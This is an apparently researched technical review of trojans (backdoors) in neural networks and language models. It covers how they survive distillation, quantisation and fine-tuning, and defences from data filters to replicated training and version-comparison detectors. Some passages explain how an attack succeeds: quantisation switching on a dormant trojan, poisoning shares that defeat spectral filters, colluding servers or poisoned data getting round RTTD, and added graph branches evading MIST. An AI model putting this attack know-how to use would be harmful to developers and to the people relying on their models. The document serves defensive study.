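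Whether these trojans survived distillation depended on the pictures used. In a test with 50 ImageNet classes, they worked in at least 94% of cases when the pictures included the target class, and in none when they did not. With computer-generated pictures, the trojan worked in 95% to 100% of cases, although the student classified only 15% of clean pictures correctly. A developer who distils a model on a contractor's poisoned pictures should not expect protection either, because the teacher would give the trojan's output for every picture with a sticker.

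### Quantisation

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32, to save space and speed up calculation. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so conversion rounds each weight to the nearest of 256 levels. If a layer's weights range from −10 to 10, the levels are about 0.078 apart, and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.039. This makes no practical difference to the sticker weight of 10, which works as long as it is above 5.25.

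Rounding does not reliably remove many tiny changes either. Suppose the levels are 0.008 apart and an attacker has raised thousands of weights by 0.002. If the original weights are spread evenly between levels, about three quarters of them round to the same level as before, and the rest cross a midpoint and round to the next level, 0.008 higher. The average increase is still 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002. Rounding therefore preserves the change on average, though it adds some noise that might spoil a delicate trojan.

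Quantisation can even switch on an inactive trojan. For example, a unit might add up 100 bright trigger pixels, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.006, and have a bias of −0.6. Its output is max(0, 0.6 − 0.6) = 0, so the trigger has no effect. If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, each weight becomes 0.01 and the output becomes max(0, 1.0 − 0.6) = 0.4. If the unit connects to the target label's score with a weight of 20, it then adds 8 points to that score, enough to change the answer in the sticker example.

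A test of the original network would find nothing wrong, even if the tester knew the trigger. The detector in *No Soundness in the Real World*, described earlier, similarly responds to the numerical precision of the calculation. A developer should therefore test the quantised version that the cars will run, using the same arithmetic as the cars.

### Conditions for survival

| Condition | Effect on survival | Strength of evidence |
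|---|---|---|
| The trojan avoids weights that honest training changes most | It usually lasts about two to five times as long, but still fades | Moderate: several federated tasks, mostly from one team |
| The trojan uses the stable parts of a continual-learning network | It persists through later tasks | Limited: one study |
| The trojan is strong, and clean training does not oppose it | More of it survives fine-tuning | Moderate for language-model agents |
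| The trojan is in layers that the developer keeps fixed | It succeeds 97% to 100% of the time | Strong: four tasks, though one team |
| The developer retrains layers before the latent trojan | It disappears | Limited: one face model |
| The trojan is in the graph, and the developer keeps the graph | It survives even training from random weights | Fairly strong: a direct comparison and a survey |
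| Every gradient is zero | Gradient descent cannot change it | A proof, but for an impractical network |
| The developer prunes and fine-tunes the network | The result depends on the trigger | Limited: few networks, and the effects of the two steps are hard to separate |
| The developer distils the network on clean pictures | Ordinary trojans disappear, but those tied to common features can survive | Fairly strong: large-scale tests, but one study |
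| The developer quantises the network | Trojans can survive, disappear or become active | Weak: arithmetic and one related hand-built example |

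## How can a trojan be kept out during retraining?

To keep a trojan out during retraining, a developer can check the new pictures, change how the network learns from them, or check the company that does the training. Checking the data is harder for an update than for a first training run, because even clean new data is expected to differ from the old data. Suppose the traffic-sign developer collects pictures for version 9 after the first winter. Snow-covered signs and signs with yellow stickers both differ from everything in the old training set. If the developer throws out every outlier, version 9 will not learn about snow, but if he keeps them all, it may learn the trojan.

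### Telling drift from poison

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studied models that classify network traffic or Android apps as malicious or benign, and looked for a way to distinguish poisoned samples from drift. Many existing drift detectors do not help with this. Some detect a rise in the error rate, but a poisoned sample with a correct label may cause no error. Others measure how far new samples lie from old ones, and could pass poisoned samples on for retraining as examples of drift.

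Their method adds noise to a sample and measures how much the model's output changes. Let z_0 be the model's "malware" logit for the original sample. The program then replaces the M most important features with values from other samples, repeats this many times, and takes the average logit z_M. The score is:

change = 100 · |z_M − z_0| / |z_0|

For example, a logit that moves from −4 to 5 has changed by 225%. Yudin and colleagues expected triggered samples to change most, because the model's answer for them depends on the trigger, which noise can destroy. They expected drifted samples to change less, and familiar ones least. STRIP, described earlier, instead flags samples whose outputs change little, because it relies on the trigger surviving the change to the input, while the noise here is meant to break it.

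For the network test, the researchers turned each traffic session into a 28-by-28 greyscale image and trained convolutional networks on these images. They used a clean-label attack, adding the trigger to 5% of the benign training samples and leaving their labels unchanged. To imitate drift, they left one source of traffic, such as Gmail or the Tinba botnet, out of training. They trained 12 trojaned networks and kept the eight with attack success rates above 75%.

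In a network that had never seen Gmail, replacing 100 features changed the logit by about 225% for triggered samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When Tinba was the missing source, triggered samples still stood out at higher noise levels, but Tinba looked much like familiar traffic. The best cut-off across the eight networks was a change of about 140% to 160%, which is close to the Gmail average, so the filter might also reject many drifted samples. DUBIOUS, an earlier detector from the same group, caught 96% of poisoned samples, but its overall error rate was 32% and rose to 72% when Gmail represented drift.

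The Android test used 152,188 apps from 2015 and 2016, a fully connected network and a poison ratio of 2%. The drifted samples were malware from families with very few known members, which the detectors classified barely better than chance. Triggered samples again changed the most, followed by drifted samples, but Yudin and colleagues give no detection rate for this test. CADE, a published drift detector, could not separate triggered samples from drifted ones.

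Yudin and colleagues call these results preliminary in their abstract, and the results do not show whether the method can keep a trojan out of an update. They tested only models that already contained the trojan. They describe this as the worst case for the defender, but their method depends on it, because destroying the trigger with noise should not affect a network that has not learned it. The method would therefore probably miss the first batch of stickered signs. The researchers also did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so nobody knows how much the filter would lower the attack success rate of the next version.

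The percentage change in the logit is also an unreliable measure. If the model is unsure about a sample, the logit may be close to zero, so a small move from 0.1 to 0.4 counts as a 300% change. Models are especially likely to be unsure about drifted samples.

### Filtering by internal representation

Older filters examine the values inside a network. The developer trains a network on all the suspect data, including any poisoned pictures, and records a late layer's output for each picture. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), this can expose the poisoned pictures because they all share the trigger, so their internal values become more alike as the network learns to connect the trigger with the target label.

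*Spectral signatures*, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, uses this similarity. For each label, the developer:

1. takes the internal values a_i of every picture with that label and subtracts their average ā;
2. finds the direction v along which the results vary most;
3. gives each picture the score s_i = ((a_i − ā)·v)²;
4. removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains again on the rest.

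*Activation clustering*, from the same year, divides the pictures with each label into two groups. It first compresses the network's internal values to a few numbers per picture. A procedure called k-means then assigns each picture to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), which applies the method to network traffic, explains that triggered samples should activate different neurons and so form their own group. In an image data set, a group is suspect if it is much smaller than the other.

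*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, using a small residual network and a white square as the trigger. The spectral column below gives the chance that a poisoned picture scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column follows from the class sizes.

| Data | Poison ratio | Poisoned share of the target class | Spectral signatures | Poisoned pictures flagged by clustering |
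|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison ratio, although the trojan worked on 97.2% of triggered pictures. Tamang had set clustering to flag a group only if it made up at most 35% of its class, which probably explains why it flagged nothing when half the class was poisoned. He doesn't explain the spectral failure, but the sticker example suggests a reason. The "speed limit" class in that example contained 1,000 genuine pictures and 1,000 altered ones. If the main difference between them is a unit that outputs 1 for a sticker and 0 otherwise, the unit's average output is 0.5. Every picture, genuine or altered, then lies 0.5 from the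 average and scores 0.25. With only 100 altered pictures, the average would be 0.09, and an altered picture would score 0.83 against 0.008 for a genuine one.

The poisoned share of the target class therefore matters more than the overall poison ratio, and the problem is worse in data sets with many classes. In CIFAR-100, each class holds 1% of the pictures. If an attacker poisons 5% of the data and relabels it all as one class, the poisoned pictures outnumber the clean ones in that class five to one. The clean pictures are then the outliers, so the filter would tend to remove them.

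Tests that include retraining fit this account. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on published defences at their default settings. With spectral signatures as the defence on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was 41.4% at a poison ratio of 0.5%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. Part of this rise is probably due to stronger trojans. Tuning each defence might have lowered the success rates.

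Default settings can also make a filter that works well on one dataset fail on another. On ImageNet, Abad and colleagues found that only one defence, a filter called Meta-Sift, combined near-zero attack success with high clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same filter left clean accuracy at about 12%, even when the data contained no poison.

A developer with plenty of data can remove more of it than necessary without much harm. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tests another outlier filter on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers removed the most suspicious pictures and retrained the model from scratch. Removing 1% of the data was enough to keep out a trojan with a patch trigger, and 5% was enough for the other kinds of trigger. Removing 10% hardly affected ordinary performance, perhaps because pictures collected from the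 web include many useless ones.

An update set is usually smaller than the original training set, and its outliers may be the reason for the update. A few hundred snow-covered stop signs, for example, could form a small cluster and be flagged as poisoned. Even without drift, clustering flagged at least 3% of the pictures in two of Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data. An attacker can also keep triggered pictures from forming a separate cluster. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point to attacks such as Adaptive Blend, which make triggered and clean pictures hard to separate inside the network.

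### Learning from known poison

Many filters compare new data with a set of pictures that the developer has verified as clean. The methods reviewed in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assume between 100 and 10,000 such pictures. Poisoned pictures are hard to spot when their labels are correct and the changes are faint. In a study that *SAGE* cites, professional inspectors missed over 86% of such pictures. The same study found that five of the filters that rely on a clean set failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

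A clean set has another drawback for updates. It can only show that a picture differs from the clean ones, and drifted pictures differ too. Han and colleagues therefore also use a few verified poisoned pictures. They train a feature extractor on a separate data set and use it to compare each new picture with the verified ones. The new picture's score is a weighted average over the verified pictures, with each poisoned one counted as 1 and each clean one as 0. The weights are proportional to e^(τ·similarity), so a larger τ gives the closest matches more influence. A snow-covered sign would then be suspect only if it resembled the known poisoned pictures more than the known clean ones.

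Some attacks use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. In every test against such attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures. It discarded less than 2% of the data, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Han and colleagues also report success against four trojan attacks. SAGE needs poisoned examples from the data set it is cleaning, so it suits a developer who has already found some. If the contractor's stickered signs were discovered after version 8, a few of them could help to clean the rest of the collection.

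### Limiting what suspicious pictures can teach

*Anti-backdoor learning* (ABL) changes the training itself. A network often learns a trigger faster than it learns ordinary classes, so the poisoned pictures soon have an unusually low loss. In the sticker example, the altered pictures ended with a loss of 0.009 and the clean ones with 0.046. Abbasi and colleagues describe two stages. Early in training, ABL sets aside the pictures with the lowest loss. Later, it makes the network unlearn them, which means moving the weights so that the loss on those pictures rises. In simplified form, the second stage minimises:

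L = L_kept − L_isolated

Each isolated picture then weakens the link between the trigger and the target label, so the developer can use the poisoned pictures to remove the trojan. ABL does not require a clean data set, but the developer has to control the training.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, compared ABL with seven other published defences and their own, on 11 attacks against CIFAR-10. Five of the attacks show the pattern:

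| Attack | No defence | ABL | CLIP-guided defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 93.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended pattern | 99.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.9% | 81.2% | 0.3% |
| Pattern with correct labels (SIG) | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| False labels on unchanged pictures (FLIP) | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.5% |

ABL reduced attack success to about 5% or less for six of the 11 attacks and left it above 80% for the other five. It also lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points on average and took about twice as long as ordinary training. ABL fails when poisoned pictures are not easier to learn than clean ones, as with FLIP, whose poisoned pictures have a high loss. Its clean accuracy can also fall sharply as the share of poisoned data grows. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy with ABL was 79.9% without poison, 53.1% at a poison ratio of 5% and 17.9% at 20%.

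Fine-tuning may make ABL even less reliable. The old version of the sign classifier already has a loss of 0.046 on familiar clean pictures, compared with 5.30 on stickered ones. Because ABL isolates low-loss pictures, in the first steps it could isolate the clean pictures and keep the poisoned ones. A developer could avoid this by training a new network from scratch to find the low-loss pictures, but that would take much of the time that fine-tuning saves.

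Xu and colleagues propose adding a check by CLIP. If CLIP gives a picture's label a very low probability, the label may be false. If the suspect network fits a picture unusually well early in its training, the picture may contain a trigger. The developer then fine-tunes the network to keep what it learned from clean pictures, unlearn the suspicious ones and match CLIP's predictions on them. On German traffic signs, this lowered average attack success from 94.4% to 1.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 96.8%.

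This approach might handle some drift better, because CLIP may recognise a snow-covered stop sign that the old classifier misreads, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. Their method also failed completely against one attack on house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%. Xu and colleagues designed the defence that performed best and also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

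### Repeating an outside company's training

Clean data offer little protection if a hired company can secretly change the training. Jia and colleagues propose a check called RTTD ("replicate training to detect"). The customer has one company do all the training in blocks of k steps and return the weights after each block. For some blocks, the customer also has other companies repeat the training with the same starting weights, data and settings, then compares the resulting weights.

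Results from honest servers differ slightly because training involves random choices, such as the order of the pictures. But they should differ less from one another than from a result with a trojan. With 16 servers, for example, the customer compares 120 distances, one for each pair of results. If eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs come from two honest servers, so the customer looks for the 28 distances that are closest to one another. A statistical test then checks whether enough of the primary server's distances fit that cluster.

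Comparing the weights directly is risky, because a malicious company can use a low learning rate to keep its weights close to the honest ones. Jia and colleagues instead compare the models' behaviour using a measure called Zest, which hides different parts of reference pictures and records how each part affects each model's answers. Attackers who knew the measure, and even the reference pictures, could not make their models look honest.

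The tests covered CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet, with eight honest servers and eight that each inserted a different trojan. RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers (99.6%) correctly. Its one mistake was a false alarm about an honest server, so it caught every malicious one, although the abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious servers caught.

The cost depends on how much training the customer repeats. If there are T steps in total and the customer repeats m blocks on n − 1 other servers, then:

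- extra training steps = m·k·(n − 1)
- chance of checking any one given step = m·k/T

The CIFAR-10 job had 45 blocks of 2,000 steps. Repeating nine of them on 15 other servers adds 270,000 steps, three times as many as the original job, and gives a 20% chance of checking any particular step. An attacker who needs to interfere in many blocks is more likely to be caught. The standard test needed about six honest servers, so a customer with eight could tolerate two malicious ones. Variants worked with five or even three servers, but they relied on an arbitrary threshold or on sending each server the same job several times.

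Replication may suit updates better than first training runs, because fine-tuning is short. An update of five epochs would fit in a single block, and a customer could repeat it on seven other servers for seven times the cost of a small job. But the learning rate has to stay low. When Jia and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1, the honest results differed so much that the method could no longer reliably find their cluster. The schedule that removed trojans in the Chicago tests raises and lowers the learning rate, with a peak of 0.5, so a developer may be unable to combine the two defences.

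RTTD also assumes that the companies do not work together. If there are at least as many colluding malicious companies as honest ones, their matching results can mislead the customer. Poisoned data are a simpler way around the check. If the customer's own pictures include stickered stop signs, every honest company will train the same trojan into the model, and the results will agree.

### What the defender has to hold

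| Defence | Data required | Control required | Use to someone with only the finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test (Yudin and colleagues) | New samples and some earlier training samples | Access to the model's logits | Possible, for checking inputs if the file already contains the trojan |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The full training set, including any poison | Access to internal values, and retraining | None |
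| SAGE | The training set and a few verified clean and poisoned pictures | Data selection and retraining | None |
| ABL | The training set, with no clean set | The whole training process | None |
| CLIP-guided defence | The training set and a public CLIP model | Training and fine-tuning | None |
| RTTD | Training data that the customer trusts | The settings, the starting weights and several independent companies | None, unless the supplier provides all of these |

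The recipient of a finished file could ask the supplier to sign a statement that it used one of these defences, but this statement would have the same limits as any other provenance record.

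## Can comparing a new version with the old one reveal a trojan?

Most defences that keep a trojan out during retraining need the training data, so they are of little use to a developer who receives a finished update from a supplier. If he trusts the version already running on his devices, he can use it as a *reference version* and check whether the new version differs from it in the way a trojan-free update would. Earlier detectors were applied to one model alone, and their weaknesses explain why the comparison might help.

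### Trigger reconstruction

*Trigger reconstruction* is a search for a small change to the input that makes a classifier give many pictures the same label. Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this search into a trojan detector in *Neural Cleanse*. Making a clean classifier label every sign "speed limit" requires changing much of each picture, but if the classifier has the sticker trojan, a patch the size of the sticker is enough. The developer can therefore find the smallest patch that works for each label and check whether one is suspiciously small.

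He needs the model and some clean pictures with correct labels. For a label t, the program adds a patch to each picture x, which gives a patched picture x′. As in the earlier formula for a visible patch, the mask m sets where the patch goes and δ is its pattern. The program keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust m and δ, so as to minimise:

L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

The first term is low when the network gives x′ the label t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets how much this size matters. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the network labels more than 99% of the pictures t when the finished patch is applied.

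The program repeats this for every label and compares the sizes. Let M be the median size and MAD the median distance of the sizes from M. A patch of size s then has this *anomaly index*:

|s − M| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant puts the index on the same scale as a number of standard deviations. The developer treats a label as suspect if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

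For example, suppose a classifier has five labels and the smallest patches cover 16, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 74, 10, 0, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 10. The first label has an index of 74 / 14.8 = 5.0, well above the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks, four with a white square as the trigger and two face-recognition networks from the TrojanNN attack. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks all had an index below 2. In two of the trojaned networks, the method also flagged labels that had no trojan, including 23 in a network that recognises 1,283 people.

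The reconstructed patch can differ from the attacker's trigger. For a network that reads German traffic signs, the patch had a size of 14.7, close to the trigger's 16, and appeared in the same corner. For one of the TrojanNN networks, the patch had a size of 311, much smaller than the trigger's 3,481, and appeared in a different place. Either kind of patch reveals the target label and can help the developer remove the trojan.

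The search is slow when there are many labels. On the network that has a label for each of 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping the search early for unpromising labels cut the total to 1.3 hours.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers clustered on the target label, the warning sign that Liu and colleagues had noticed in TrojanNN. This check consistently failed to expose the trojan in the traffic-sign network.

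### Trojans that have started to fade

Requiring a patch to work on 99% of pictures can hide a trojan that an update has weakened. In the example with five labels, suppose clean fine-tuning has weakened the trojan so that the 16-pixel trigger now works on only 70% of pictures. The search has to enlarge the patch, perhaps to 75 pixels, to reach 99%. The index then falls from 5.0 to 1.0, and the classifier looks clean although the trigger still works on most pictures.

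The experiments in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* found this effect on CIFAR-10. The team inserted each trojan in the first training run and then tested Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a related detector that also looks for the smallest trigger. These are the average indices before and after one clean update:

| Model | Neural Cleanse, before | Neural Cleanse, after | TABOR, before | TABOR, after |
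|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.52 | not reported | 1.84 | not reported |
| Patch (BadNets) | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blended pattern | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

Before the update, both detectors separated the trojaned models from the clean ones on average, though TABOR did so only narrowly for two of the trojans. After the update, only TABOR's index for the blended trigger was still above 2.

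Accepting patches that work less often only partly solves the problem. At a threshold of 75%, clean models stayed below 2 and both detectors still flagged the patch and blended trojans, but both missed the warping trojan. At 50%, Neural Cleanse gave clean models an average index of 2.27, higher than the 2.11 it gave models with the blended trojan. At 25%, TABOR gave clean models 3.31, higher than any of the trojaned ones.

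The Chicago team found that these lower thresholds can make clean models look trojaned. It tried them only on models that had not yet been updated, so its results don't show how many fading trojans they would catch.

### Activation spectra

A developer who has a reference version of a network can check an update for a trojan without finding the trigger. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) applies an idea from software engineering, where programmers test each new version of a program against the previous one. The paper's method, MIST, measures how much the network's internal values changed during an update and checks whether fine-tuning without a trojan would have changed them that much.

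Comparing single neurons would not work well, because two honest training runs can give the same neuron quite different values. The distribution of values across a whole layer is more stable. MIST therefore uses *activation spectra*, which are histograms of a layer's values before the non-linear function. It builds one spectrum for each class c in four steps:

1. It runs a set of clean test pictures through the network and keeps those that the network assigns to class c.
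2. It records the values in the last convolutional layer for these pictures and rescales them to lie between −1 and 1.
3. It divides this range into equal bins and counts the values in each.
4. It divides the counts by their total, so that the bins add up to 1.

The distance between the old and new spectra for a class is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding bins. Suppose three bins hold 20%, 60% and 20% of the values in the old version and 27%, 53% and 20% in the new one. The distance is √(0.07² + 0.07² + 0²) = 0.10.

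To interpret that number, the developer needs to know what a trojan-free update produces, so he simulates several. He splits the trusted original training data in half, trains a network from scratch on one half, fine-tunes it on the other, and records the distance for every class. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times with different splits. The results give the average distance for each class, how much it varies, and the correlations between classes.

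When a real update arrives, the developer puts its distances into a list d, with one entry per class, and computes the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

D² = (d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ)

Here μ is the list of average distances from the simulated updates, and Σ is the distances' covariance matrix, which describes how much each distance varies and how they vary together. If the distances follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. Pasini and colleagues set the threshold at the value that 99.9% of clean updates should stay below.

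### An example with two classes

Suppose the classifier has only two classes. In the simulated updates, the average distances are 0.10 and 0.12, both with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two distances are uncorrelated. The formula then reduces to taking the number of standard deviations each distance lies from its average, squaring the two numbers and adding them. With two classes, the threshold is 13.8.

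A new version with distances of 0.20 and 0.14 scores:

D² = (0.10/0.02)² + (0.02/0.02)² = 25 + 1 = 26

This is well above 13.8, so MIST flags the update. A version with distances of 0.12 and 0.13 scores:

D² = (0.02/0.02)² + (0.01/0.02)² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

MIST accepts this one.

Correlations matter because some updates change every class more than usual. Suppose the two distances have a correlation of 0.8, and an update puts both of them two standard deviations above average. The score is 4.4, but it would be 8 if the distances were uncorrelated. If one distance is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the score is 40, because honest updates hardly ever produce that combination.

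The formula also penalises changes that are too small. A file identical to the old version would have distances of 0 and 0 and a score of 25 + 36 = 61, so MIST would flag it. The simulated updates therefore have to be similar in size to the real ones. A developer who simulates updates with half of his training data and then fine-tunes briefly on a few thousand pictures may get false alarms simply because the real update is too small.

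### Results on four data sets

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 networks with eight attacks, among them BadNets, TrojanNN, warping and a blended pattern. The faces came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the network sorted them into eight classes according to make-up, smiling and whether the mouth was open. For each attack and data set, they tested ten trojaned and ten clean models. They ran the same models through Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that do not use a reference version. ABS stimulates neurons artificially to find any that force one label, and FeatureRE reconstructs the trigger's effect inside the network rather than in the picture. The last four columns show the share of models that each detector classified correctly, averaged over the attacks:

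| Data | Classes | Trojaned models MIST caught | MIST | FeatureRE | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77 of 80 | 98% | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| House numbers | 10 | 72 of 80 | 95% | 79% | 79% | 76% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 68% | 75% | 54% |
| Faces | 8 | 57 of 80 | 86% | 69% | 69% | 58% |

MIST's average accuracy was 95%, which slightly overstates how well it finds trojans. It caught 286 of 320 trojaned models (89%), but half of each accuracy figure comes from clean models, and it flagged none of those. The same ten clean models appear to have been used for all eight attacks on a data set, making 40 in total. Neural Cleanse caught 58% of the trojaned models and flagged 12 of the 40 clean ones, including seven of the ten traffic-sign networks.

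The hardest trojan for MIST to detect was SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to pictures and leaves their labels correct. MIST caught seven of ten SIG trojans on CIFAR-10 and on faces, and six of ten on house numbers. On faces, it caught only half of the warping trojans, the only case where another detector did better. Pasini and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the face pictures, which makes training less regular even without a trojan.

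The other three detectors had a harder task because they had no trusted old version to work from. The comparison therefore shows how much a developer may gain by keeping one, but not that spectra are the best way to use it.

### A second clean update

Deployed models are updated many times, so Pasini and colleagues repeated the test after one more round of clean fine-tuning, using the same simulated updates as before. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 89%.

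The fall came entirely from false alarms. MIST caught 297 of 320 trojaned models, slightly more than before, but it now flagged six of the 40 clean ones. (Three column headings in the published results are misplaced, but the stated accuracies show which counts are false alarms.) If the chi-squared threshold still applied, it would flag about one clean model in 1,000. Pasini and colleagues attribute the false alarms to legitimate changes that build up as the model moves away from the original reference.

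Six out of 40 is 15%, though with so few clean models the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. Suppose it is 15% and one update in 100 contains a trojan. Out of 100 updates, the developer would investigate about 15 clean ones and, most likely, the trojaned one. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for a car maker that releases four updates a year, but not for a repository that receives thousands of models.

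The developer can run new simulations once he has more clean data, which should reduce false alarms again. Pasini and colleagues recommend this but did not test it, and they leave open how MIST behaves over a long series of updates. MIST's tests covered only two updates, whereas the Chicago team's experiments on fading ran to 15.

### A trusted start, clean pictures and a passive attacker

MIST depends on the first version being clean. If version 7 of the traffic-sign classifier already contains a trojan, honest fine-tuning may leave most of it in place, and the change from version 7 to version 8 will look normal. This matters because trojans from the first training run usually last longest. The same problem arises if the developer replaces his reference with each version he accepts, since a missed trojan then becomes part of the reference for later versions.

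The developer also needs clean pictures. MIST uses the original training data for the simulations and a clean test set to compute the spectra, and it assumes that the developer can verify a small sample of the new data. These requirements are reasonable for a developer who trained the first version, but a company that bought its classifier from a supplier might have no training data.

More seriously, MIST assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. The simulated updates split one data set at random, so they contain no drift. An update that adds the first pictures of snow could shift the spectra further than any simulated update did. The published tests do not show whether MIST can distinguish such an update from a trojaned one. A developer who knows when each picture was taken could make the simulations more realistic by training on summer pictures and fine-tuning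 on winter ones.

Fifteen simulated updates are also very few for 43 classes. The covariance matrix has 946 separate entries, which must be estimated from only 645 numbers. Without a correction, the matrix would have no inverse and the score could not be calculated. MIST uses *Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one that ignores correlations. The mixed matrix has an inverse, but the score no longer follows the chi-squared distribution exactly, so the 99.9% is only nominal. The perfect result on traffic signs suggests that the trojans there changed the spectra so much that precision hardly mattered. More simulations would help, but each one requires training another network from scratch.

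The attackers in these tests did not know about MIST and used the default settings of a public toolkit. Pasini and colleagues did not vary the poison ratio, and an attacker who poisoned fewer pictures would probably change the spectra less. An attacker who controlled the training could also try to keep the spectra close to those of a clean update, but nobody has measured how well that would work.

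Some known attacks should pass MIST without any such effort, because MIST measures only how one layer responds to clean pictures. If an attacker took an honest update and added a separate branch to the graph, as in DeepPayload, that layer would respond almost exactly as it does in the honest update. To catch the trojan, the developer would have to notice the added branch. Whether some trojans must escape every test of this kind is a theoretical question.

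### Comparing the weights

The developer could skip the pictures and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Tanveer tried this on the open-weight language models described earlier. For each row of a weight matrix, the program computes the size r of its change, and then how unusual that is among all the rows:

z = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

The weight comparison flags any row with a z-score above 3. In Phi-2, where the trojan had changed very few weights, the highest z-score was 226, so the comparison exposed an edit that ordinary test prompts had missed.

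A score of 226 mostly reflects how isolated the change was. If only one row out of N changes, its z-score is √(N − 1) however large the change is, which gives 226 for 51,200 rows. Two other language models had scores of 105 and 92 even though their trojans did not work when Tanveer tested them.

Honest fine-tuning can also produce high scores. Tanveer compared three altered copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights:

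| Altered copy | Matrices changed | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan from direct editing | 3 | 20.4 |
| Trojan from fine-tuning on poisoned text | 196 | 14.6 |
| Honest fine-tuning, no trojan | 196 | 14.1 |

The program flagged all three, and the last two are almost indistinguishable. The test included only one copy of each kind, and the honest copy was trained on about half as many examples as the poisoned one. Still, a fixed cut-off of 3 cannot distinguish a malicious update from an honest one when honest fine-tuning produces a value several times higher. MIST avoids this problem by measuring honest updates first. A developer could do the same with weights, though Tanveer did not.

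Weight comparison is more useful when the developer knows which weights an honest update should change. If the supplier says it retrained only the last two layers, any change to an earlier layer is suspicious. If the supplier says it repackaged the model without changing its weights, a hash would reveal any edit, and the comparison would show where it is.

Tanveer also tried to insert trojans while limiting how noticeable the weight changes were. None of the nine completed attempts produced the full target output. This is mildly encouraging, but Tanveer does not take it as proof that such an attack would always fail.

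Without a reference version, the same set of tools could not clear any of the 22 language models it checked for suspicious outputs and unusual internal values. It correctly identified four of the five models with trojans, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Tanveer had refined the rules using some of these models, so the tools might do worse on new ones.

### Fast checks without a reference version

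*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a detector for image classifiers that needs neither a reference version nor pictures. HTell tests only the network's *head*, the last layers that turn internal values into class scores. It feeds the head random numbers in place of the values that a picture would produce, and averages the probabilities the head gives to each class. If one class gets an unusually high average, HTell flags it as the likely target label.

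This works because inserting a trojan tends to bias the head towards the target label in general. Suppose a head takes 512 input values and normally gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10% when those values are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the trojan has raised each of the target label's 512 weights by 0.01, the label's logit rises by about 512 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.56, which takes its probability from about 10% to about 59%. Each change is too small to make a weight look unusual, but with random inputs the changes add up in the logit.

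Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 trojaned and 426 clean models from four data sets. HTell found 99.0% of the trojans, together with their target labels, and flagged 2.1% of the clean models. Each check took about 13 milliseconds on a graphics processor and an average of 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, so a car could probably run the check itself before installing an update.

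They also retested older detectors on a smaller set of models. On CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a larger set of everyday objects, Neural Cleanse detected 53% to 61% of trojans and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of clean models. It also performed poorly in the MIST study. Its results were much better in the original tests, which used only visible patches and watermarks.

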